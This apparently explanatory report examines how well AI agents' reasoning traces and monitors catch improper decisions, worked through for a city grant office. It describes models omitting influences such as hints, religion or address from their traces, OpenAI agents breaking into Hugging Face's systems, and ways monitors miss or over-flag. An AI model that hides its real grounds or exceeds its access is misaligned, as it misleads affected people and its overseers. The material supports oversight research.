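Young graded the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The other searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, a reordering of the answers, which rarely changed the result.

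| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

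The professor hint moves from second lowest to highest, probably because a phrase search counts any trace that mentions the professor, even one with no statement that the professor's opinion settled the matter. When "Mill Road" appears in a trace, a monitor at the grant office also has to distinguish a mention from a statement that it decided the case.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. The difference doesn't show that the model became more candid, because Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime. It is therefore risky to use any of these percentages to predict how often an agent will disclose its real reasons at work.

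Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the traces with the models' final answers. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. An office that stores only the agent's closing explanation, or copies it into a decision letter, could lose most of the evidence.

Most public evidence about the newest proprietary models comes from their developers. According to *Transparency Disclosures*, no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in audits of its latest models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

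Hint experiments may also be becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that these tests work only on models that are influenced by the hints, which happens less often as models improve. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely, and the trace might then accurately set out the argument that led to its answer. This is a fair defence of the trace as a record of reasoning, but it is little help to a monitor, which needs to know about the influence the trace left out.

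### When the agent finds the information itself

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message. A grant agent would instead find the address in a file it opened with a tool, and would have to infer the neighbourhood from the street. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests both differences on 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

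One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn the user's politics from a plain summary or from raw material such as emails and browsing history, and either could arrive in the user's message or through a tool. The researchers measured how often an answer followed the user's preference although the trace recorded no decision to tailor it:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

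If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

On every model, the unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came through a tool. Traces were least likely to record the decision when the model also had to infer the preference. A grant agent would encounter a neighbourhood under both conditions.

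Coincidence may explain part of this. Each scenario had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by luck, and the trace would then have no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm side without the cue. But only 43% to 58% of the answers matched, and the match rate was lowest in the condition where traces recorded the decision least often.

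Asking the models for better records had limited success. The researchers instructed them to give the source of each relevant fact and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven of the 15 models, but on four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the unrecorded share rose for user messages.

GPT-5.6-Luna also monitored the largest model of each family, scoring how far that model had tailored each answer. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read the trace. Compared with seeing only the context and the answer, reading the trace added 0.01 to 0.02 when the information came from the user and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, benefited slightly from the trace in both cases.

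### Hiring, loans and admissions

Exam questions with planted hints are a long way from decisions about people. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that nobody had planted, in tasks where seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. Their method does not need a list of suspected biases:

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes features that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or the formality of the writing.
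2. For each feature, a model writes two versions of every test file, one that brings the feature out and one that removes or reverses it. Another model screens out features whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides both versions.
4. The researchers report an unmentioned influence if the decisions differ in one direction more often than chance would explain, and if at most 30% of the traces from the changed decisions cite the feature.

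A trace that dismissed a feature as irrelevant was supposed to count as citing it, so the method leans towards giving traces the benefit of the doubt. It still found unmentioned influences in every task:

| Task | Files | Some of the unmentioned influences |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Five models favoured women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. |
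| Loans | 2,500 | Gemma 3 27B favoured fluent English by 4.8 points and formal writing by 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority religions by 3.7. |
| Admissions | 1,500 | Four models favoured applicants from ethnic minorities. Three favoured women. |

In the loan decisions, Claude cited religion in its reasoning traces in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. Religion had an effect of 3.7 percentage points, which would amount to a net 370 decisions over 10,000 applications.

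The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure, since about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on a model they had instructed to be biased. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 they had told it to state openly.

The models differed greatly in how often they mentioned such features. For one feature related to race, GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6% of ordinary traces and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. Grok often mentioned a detail and then called it irrelevant, so its traces would give a monitor more material but also more chances to misinterpret it. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to make it disclose more of what influenced its decisions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned influences on loan decisions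 as a comparable model without that training.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the particular biases may have changed. Some influences were discussed openly in the traces, such as where an applicant lived, which affected some hiring decisions.

### The same application, twice

The city can run this kind of counterfactual test on its own agent. It runs 1,000 past applications through a copy of the agent connected to test registers, then runs them again with each address changed to one in another neighbourhood. Both addresses must be in the city and pass the residence check, so that the change affects none of the approved criteria.

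Suppose approvals fall from 620 to 550, and 10 traces mention the neighbourhood. If the agent always treats identical files identically, at least 70 decisions depended on the neighbourhood. The number could be higher, because 85 lost approvals and 15 new ones would produce the same totals. Even if all 10 of those traces belong to decisions that changed, a monitor that only reads traces can catch only 10 of at least 70, so it misses about 86% or more.

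In practice, a model may decide the same file differently on different occasions. The city should therefore also run the unchanged files twice, to learn how many decisions change by chance. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, compares the two directions of change:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of approvals that became refusals, and c is the number of refusals that became approvals. With b = 85 and c = 15, χ² is 70² ÷ 100 = 49. Chance alone would produce a χ² above 3.84 about one time in twenty. The net loss of 70 approvals has a margin of error of about ±19.

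It can be hard to change only one thing in a file. If an applicant's address is changed but the covering letter still mentions a school near the old one, the file may look inconsistent, and the agent may refuse it for that reason. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate features because the two versions of the files did not isolate the feature well enough.

The test also makes the traces more useful. In the loan example, the agent treated the same debts as a decisive problem in one trace and a minor one in the other. A monitor that reads both traces can look for an approved criterion that the agent applied strictly to one applicant and leniently to an otherwise identical one, even if the real cause appears in neither trace.

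A test for the influence of neighbourhoods won't detect the influence of spelling or employers, so the city also needs a way to find other factors that may have influenced a decision. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, guesses at its causes, then edits the prompt and reruns it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, which most offices could afford to repeat.

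Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading activations could replace the reruns. They gave a predictor model the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of three activation-reading tools, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audit, improved the predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

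The city could also ask the agent which changes to the file would have altered its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at this, gaining 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The answers could give the city more features to test, but it would still have to rerun the files to check whether they were right.

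### What traces are still good for

There is a strong case for reading traces on hard tasks. In 2025 work summarised by Arcuschin and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues distinguish written reasoning that rationalises an answer from written reasoning that computes it. They found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task forces them to reason in writing. If the grant agent misread one of the 200 bank transfers, the mistake would probably appear in its running totals.

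Mayne and colleagues make a case that also covers easier decisions. They reason that an explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict what it will do with a similar file. Predictor models saw a case and another model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a case that differed in one or two features. They did this with and without the model's explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

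gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The conclusion held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. The difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it suggests that a model's explanations contain information about the model that an outsider could not simply guess.

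However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it should not intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The gain from explanations was smallest on moral dilemmas like this one (6%) and largest on diagnosing diabetes (43%).

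These results are compatible with the hiring and loan findings, because an observer can learn a good deal from explanations about the main grounds for a model's decisions even if they omit an influence that changes 4% of those decisions. Mayne and colleagues also found that the misleading explanations in their income task had more to do with education and occupation than with sex or race, so most of the failures there did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. A city has to catch every unapproved ground, whatever the motive, so this finding is only partly reassuring.

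Monitoring works less well for a routine eligibility decision, because the agent doesn't need to write out its reasoning to reach one. If the agent writes that the neighbourhood counted against an applicant, the city has good reason to investigate, but it learns little about whether the neighbourhood mattered from a trace that doesn't mention it. In a fraud investigation across dozens of documents, more of the agent's real reasoning would appear in the trace, although Korbak and colleagues caution that even on hard tasks the visible part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

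### When the law requires the true reason

The law requires explanations for some decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Suppose a lender had used Claude Sonnet 4 in the religion example and copied the reason for the refusal from its trace into the letter to the applicant. The applicant would have read that their debts were too high for their income, and might then have spent a year paying off debts without learning that the same debts were acceptable in the other version of the file. The act also forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, but the letter would have given the applicant no grounds to complain. The lender could have sent it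 in good faith, and a monitor would have found that it matched the trace.

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that systems must not become harder to scrutinise as they become more capable. Their opening examples are agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems, but more ordinary decisions raise the same problem. An applicant who appeals against a refusal needs to know which reason to contest, and the official who defends the refusal needs to know that the stated reason is the true one.

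The city can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent less to decide. If a program refuses an application because the income is over the limit, the reason in the letter is the one that decided the case. The agent can still collect the papers and fill in the figures, which a caseworker can check against the originals. That leaves questions such as whether to accept a sworn statement after a fire. A caseworker could decide those and sign the letter, or the city could let the agent decide them and keep rerunning its files with different addresses.

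## How many false alarms come with each violation caught?

A monitor that catches nine departures out of ten and flags only 2% of proper decisions can raise about 22 false alarms for every departure it catches, because proper decisions far outnumber departures. Suppose the grant scheme grows until the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 10 of which are departures. The monitor catches 9 of them and also flags 2% of the 9,990 proper decisions, or about 200. An alarm that a caseworker opens therefore has about a 4% chance of being a real departure.

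Bayes' rule gives this share, which is the monitor's precision:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the base rate (the share of decisions that are departures), m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With b = 0.001, m = 0.1 and f = 0.02, precision is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.01998) = 4.3%.

A monitor that caught every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but for half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms a day, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

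*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about programs that search computer logs for intruders. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection rate does. The numbers were assumed, but the imbalance also occurs in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large security operation where only about one daily alert in 10,000 was related to a real attack.

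The city may not know its own base rate. In *BABA-Bench*, 28% of the runs that reached every required outcome broke a procedural rule. If departures were that common at the grant office, the same monitor would have a precision of 95%. If the city then corrected the agent's most common departures, precision would fall even though the monitor hadn't changed.

### Why balanced tests look so good

Many tests of monitors, including AutoMonitor-Bench, contain equal numbers of good and bad runs. In such a test, with 1,000 departures and 1,000 proper decisions, the grant monitor would raise 900 true alarms and 20 false ones. Its precision would be 98% and its F1 would be 0.94, compared with an F1 of 0.08 on a normal day at the grant office.

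*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a small language model trained to flag phishing and spam. On a test set where about half the emails were bad, the model's precision was 99.2%. With the same model and threshold, precision fell to 70.7% when only 2% of the emails were bad. At one bad email in 1,000, it would be about 11%.

Miss rates and false-alarm rates don't depend on the mix in this way, so a city comparing products should ask for both and work out the precision itself. It also needs a test with enough proper decisions, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on 100 of them could easily have a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which is far too high here.

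### Moving the threshold

Suppose the grant monitor scores each run from 1 to 5. These invented figures show what each possible alarm threshold would mean for one day:

| Score that raises an alarm | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Departures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2% | 15% | 9.8 | 1,499 | 0.6% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 4 or more | 30% | 0.3% | 7 | 30 | 19% |
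| 5 | 60% | 0.05% | 4 | 5 | 44% |

A ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots this trade-off. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, the vertical axis is the share of departures caught, and each threshold is a point. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line. Many of the detector studies report AUROC, which is the area under the curve.

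A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds an operator would use. Every threshold in the table except the lowest lies in the leftmost 2% of the graph, which contributes very little to the total area. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read activations. Two that also used text features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were looking for when thresholds were set for at most 5% false alarms. Another monitor, meant to predict when an agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% setting. That test used one small model and fewer cases than Gao had planned, so the zero is less reliable than the general finding that a high AUROC can accompany poor detection at usable thresholds.

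### Costs and caseworkers

The city can choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed departure against the work of clearing false alarms. In the table, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 catches two more departures a day and adds 170 false alarms. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to clear a false alarm, each extra departure caught takes about 14 hours of work. That may be worth it if the departure is a wrongful refusal that leaves a family without heating, but probably not if the agent merely skipped an address check on an applicant who does live in the city. The city could therefore set a lower threshold for refusals than for approvals.

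Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, penalized a monitor for programming agents 50 times as heavily for letting a forbidden action through as for raising a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost every action to a person. But two thirds of the 125 test actions needed a person's approval or a block, so the result is weak evidence about an office where one decision in a thousand is bad.

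It is often easier to start from the number of alarms people can read. If the caseworkers have time for 40 a day, the city should set the threshold at 4, which produces about 37. With a finer score, it could review the 40 highest-scoring runs instead. Under a fixed quota, the caseworkers would still see only 40 runs on a day when a faulty update caused 500 departures, so a sudden rise in scores should trigger a separate alarm.

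Both methods depend on the miss rate, which reviewing alarms doesn't reveal. At a threshold of 3, the monitor misses one departure a day among about 9,790 unflagged decisions. A caseworker who checked 100 of these at random every day would find a missed departure roughly every 98 days. The city could learn more by mixing in runs with known departures and counting how many the monitor flags, although the result would apply only to departures like those planted.

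### Conformal calibration

The city can also fix the false-alarm rate it will accept and let a sample of proper decisions determine the threshold. This is conformal calibration. Caseworkers confirm that n past decisions were proper, and the monitor scores them all. For each new run, the monitor computes

p = (1 + number of confirmed decisions with an equal or higher score) ÷ (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no greater than the chosen rate α. If the new decision is proper and comes from the same pool as the confirmed ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. The chance that it ranks in the top α is therefore at most α, whatever the scores look like.

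The smallest possible p is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 0.09% limit needs at least 1,111 confirmed decisions. Even then the guarantee is an average over all the samples the city might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can produce a higher rate. Gao uses a stricter version, in which the operator can be 95% sure that the threshold it actually has stays within the limit. This requires

n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − α)

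which is 59 independent proper cases for a 5% limit and about 3,330 for 0.09%. In one of Gao's tests only 23 were available, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold at all.

Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee a limit on misses. Bista and colleagues also used GPT-4o to score emails, and it gave only ten different scores. To keep false alarms below 1%, calibration had to move the threshold up to the next available score, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. A monitor that scores each run on a scale of 1 to 5 would have the same problem. In a version where GPT-4o's scores for the same email varied, averaging three of them raised the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%.

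The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the confirmed decisions with new proper ones would make no statistical difference. It fails when the applications, the rules, the agent or the monitor change. It can also fail from the start, because the decisions that caseworkers have confirmed tend to be the easy ones. When Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on another, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, against a limit of 1%. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the rate was between 18.7% and 20%, against a limit of 10%.

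A false-alarm rate above the target doesn't always mean that something has changed. Huang and colleagues calibrated PrefixGuard for 10% false alarms, and on customer-service runs it averaged between 10.8% and 13.1%. All of those tests used the same calibration sample, which may have been unrepresentative by chance.

A small change in the proper decisions can push the false-alarm rate far above a very low limit. Bista and colleagues show that the rate after a change is at most α + ε, where ε measures how far the new proper decisions differ from the old (the total variation distance). If α is 0.09% and ε is 1%, the bound is 1.09%, which would allow up to 109 false alarms a day instead of 9.

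Some monitors deal with change by raising the threshold a little after each alarm and lowering it a little otherwise. Like a baseline that keeps learning from recent runs, such a threshold can adapt to a lasting fault. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that this method keeps the alarm rate on target under any change, but that a lasting fault which raises scores by δ causes only about δ ÷ η extra alarms in total, where η is the size of the adjustment. Suppose the agent begins to weigh the neighbourhood in every decision, and this raises its scores by 2 points. With η = 0.1, the city would see about 20 extra alarms, and then the rate would return to normal even though the agent was still weighing the neighbourhood.

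### Adding a second stage

A second monitor that examines only the first one's alarms can improve precision a great deal. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| After the second stage | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

The number of alarms caseworkers have to review falls from 209 to fewer than 19, and the city misses about one more departure every two days. Anthropic's figures for auto mode suggest that this is roughly achievable. Auto mode's second stage kept about 5% of the quick filter's false alarms and 89% of its true ones.

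The second monitor's 5% false alarm rate has to hold for the decisions that the first monitor wrongly flagged, which are likely to be the confusing ones. Suppose the second monitor flags 5% of all proper decisions, or about 500 a day. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it will keep 10 of the 200 false alarms. But if both monitors react to any mention of Mill Road, all 200 may be among the 500 it flags. Precision would then be 4.1%, slightly lower than with one stage, because the second monitor would also drop some true alarms. If it kept half of the false alarms, precision would be about 8%.

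When an alarm from either monitor is enough to send a case to a caseworker, shared mistakes do a different kind of harm, because they leave more departures undetected. Two monitors that each miss 10% of departures would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. However, independent mistakes would also nearly double the false alarms, from 200 to about 396 a day.

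### Many questions and many steps

A monitor that asks several questions about a decision has several chances to be wrong. If each question raises a false alarm on a share a of proper decisions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n questions is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With seven questions at a 2% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 13%, or about 1,320 false alarms a day. With 100 questions, it is 87%. The same formula applies to checks repeated at every step of a run. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block.

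Real errors are rarely independent. Gao points out that without independence, the total false-alarm rate can be anywhere from a to n × a, which is 2% to 14% for the seven questions. It would be near 2% if all seven falsely flagged the same few odd files, and near 14% if each falsely flagged different ones. In the city's own list, code checks five of the seven questions and should raise very few false alarms if the data are correct. The other two need a reader, and at 2% each they would give a total of about 4%.

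The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the total at 0.09%, each of seven checks could have a rate of only 0.013%, and calibrating them would take almost 7,800 confirmed decisions. Repeated checks of one run allow a less wasteful method, which *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes for image generators. This method calibrates on the highest score that each proper run reached at any step, so each run counts once, however many steps it has. Huang and colleagues calibrate PrefixGuard this way.

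*GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks messages between agents running an energy network, judges many claims together. It sorts their m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

pᵢ ≤ q × i ÷ m

and flags the i claims with the smallest values. Statisticians know this as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and under suitable conditions it keeps the expected share of false flags at or below q.

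The city would gain little by applying this to the claims in one run, because in a run with no departure every flag is false. Applying it to a whole day's decisions would control something close to precision. With q = 50% and 18 decisions flagged out of 10,000, the cut-off is 0.5 × 18 ÷ 10,000 = 0.09%, the same rate as before. The city would have to hold its decision letters until the end of the day. A grant office can probably do that, but the delay rules out this approach for a monitor that must stop an action in progress.

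### Figures from monitors in use

Developers have published false-alarm figures mainly for programming agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles actions that would take it outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it may work freely. A second agent approves or denies each of these actions. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

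The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If the users were right to approve all of them, its false-alarm rate on these requests was 0.9%. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

An outside test of Anthropic's auto mode had much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, varying how clearly the user had specified the target. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones, so a forbidden action was no more likely to be blocked than an acceptable one. The counts are for the whole system, which allows some actions, such as edits to files within the project, without consulting its classifier.

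The last column shows the precision each system would have if it kept these rates at the grant office, with one departure in 1,000 decisions:

| Test | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision at the grant office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, tested by Anthropic | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |
| Codex reviewer, tested by Trębacz and colleagues | 0.9% | 9.7% | 9% |
| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks, reported by besthub.dev | 19.8% | 81.0% | 0.1% |

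In the first two rows, false alarms were measured on ordinary work and misses on separate collections of bad actions, so the pairs are only approximate. Neither developer reports what share of its monitor's alarms in actual use were justified, which is the figure a reviewer would most want.

False alarms also cause less disruption in these systems than they would for the city. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another route, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. For the city, a grant decision that raises an alarm has to wait for a caseworker.

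### What people do with too many alarms

Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore alarms when precision was low, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. Evidence from medicine and public health supports this. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, and others in which 86% to 99% of patient-monitoring alerts were false. Many of the overrides were justified. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received tens of thousands of statistical alerts each day, saw little reason to keep using them, and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

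The most direct evidence about agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with an agent that asked permission for its actions, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But the drop in refusals later in a session is hard to explain by indifference alone.

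If reviewers' attention runs out like this, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% at the best setting, which sent the reviewer 64% of the actions. The result depends on the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. The simulation may also be too optimistic about early reviews, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

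An office can reduce the load on its reviewers by sorting alarms before anyone reads them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends separate queues that send performance problems to automated investigation, odd behaviour to human review and security issues to immediate escalation. OpenAI let its automated code reviewer miss a few more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool.

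The way a question is presented may also affect how people answer it. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but they also give the user something to judge. An alarm could do the same by showing the caseworker the agent's remark about Mill Road next to the four approved criteria.

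## How much of what agents do is monitored?

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. In July, other OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The system that could have read their reasoning wasn't running. The 99.9% figure covered coding work and didn't include evaluations like this benchmark.

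Miss rates and false-alarm rates apply only to decisions that reach a monitor. Coverage describes what reaches it, and a grant office can lose departures at several points before the monitor's skill matters. Some runs may never be sent to the monitor. The agent's reasoning may be missing from the record, or present only as a summary. A rule may also have no question attached to it, or depend on facts that the record doesn't contain. The share of departures the city catches is

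share caught = R × V × K × (1 − m)

R is the share of departures that occur in runs the monitor receives. V is the share of those departures that leave evidence in the material the monitor can read. K is the share of departures with such evidence that are of a kind the monitor checks for, and m is the share of those that it misses.

Suppose the monitor receives 99% of the departures, 40% of those leave readable evidence, its questions cover 90% of that group, and it catches 90% of the departures they cover. The city then catches 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%, of all departures. Raising the share the monitor receives (R) to 99.9% would add about 0.3 percentage points, while raising the share that leaves readable evidence (V) from 40% to 50% would add about 8.

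R counts departures, which may not be spread evenly across runs. For example, a caseworker might run a separate copy of the agent for awkward cases, so that 10 of the day's 10,000 grant decisions bypass the monitor. The city could truthfully report that it monitors 99.9% of decisions. But if all 10 unmonitored decisions were departures, and so were 10 of the monitored ones, half of the day's departures would go unmonitored.

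### What the 99.9% left out

The 0.1% of coding traffic that OpenAI did not monitor came mainly from custom or local set-ups, much like the caseworker's separate copy. For the rest, the March system used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful monitor, to review everything an agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. The system sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

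That traffic did not include the July agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that guardrails the company already had in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a stronger claim from OpenAI that the reasoning monitor it had deployed by the time of the report would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Henry concludes that nobody had switched monitoring on in July, so the monitoring itself did not fail.

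OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it concerns an incident that the company had already studied in detail. A monitor that recognises a known break-in may still miss the next one. A cybersecurity tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by agents in the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Another alert in July might therefore not have stopped the agents. It would probably have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, since the company learned of it only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

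OpenAI had put its monitoring where it expected the most danger. In an August statement that the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, the company explained that it had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on their largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It had not monitored every run that used tools. The statement also set out a wider scope:

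| Period | What OpenAI monitored |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Before the July breach | Mainly internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, but not all runs with tools |
| From August 2026 | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Added after 7 August 2026 | Every use of the Astra model with tools |

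The August rule would have covered the July benchmark if the agents' model was at least as capable as Sol, but it doesn't apply to weaker models. That limit may be a sensible way to use computing power if the concern is a break-in. It would be a poor rule for a grant office, where a small, cheap model can turn down a family because of its address as easily as a large one can.

### From probes to people

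The August system starts with activation classifiers, the probes described earlier, which examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. SecurityWeek reports that these investigators look for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

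By 29 October, OpenAI had organised the system into numbered layers:

1. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are cheap enough to run constantly.
2. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, so this is where a language model first assesses the activity.
3. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can take several steps to follow up a suspicion.
4. Layer 3 is a further automated investigation.
5. People respond to what the automated layers have found.

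An arrangement like this can examine a very large amount of activity because the most resource-intensive layers receive only a little of it. However, the later layers can't catch misconduct that the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 80% of real misconduct, and each of the next three layers passes on 95% of the real cases it receives. The share of real misconduct that reaches a person is then 0.8 × 0.95³ = 69%. Making the layer 1 reviewer perfect would raise this to 72%, while improving the probes to 90% would raise it to 77%.

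Sending the reviewer a random sample of what the probes did not flag allows the operator to estimate how much misconduct the probes are missing. The sample does little to catch more misconduct, since in this example a 5% sample would raise the share that reaches the reviewer only from 80% to 81%.

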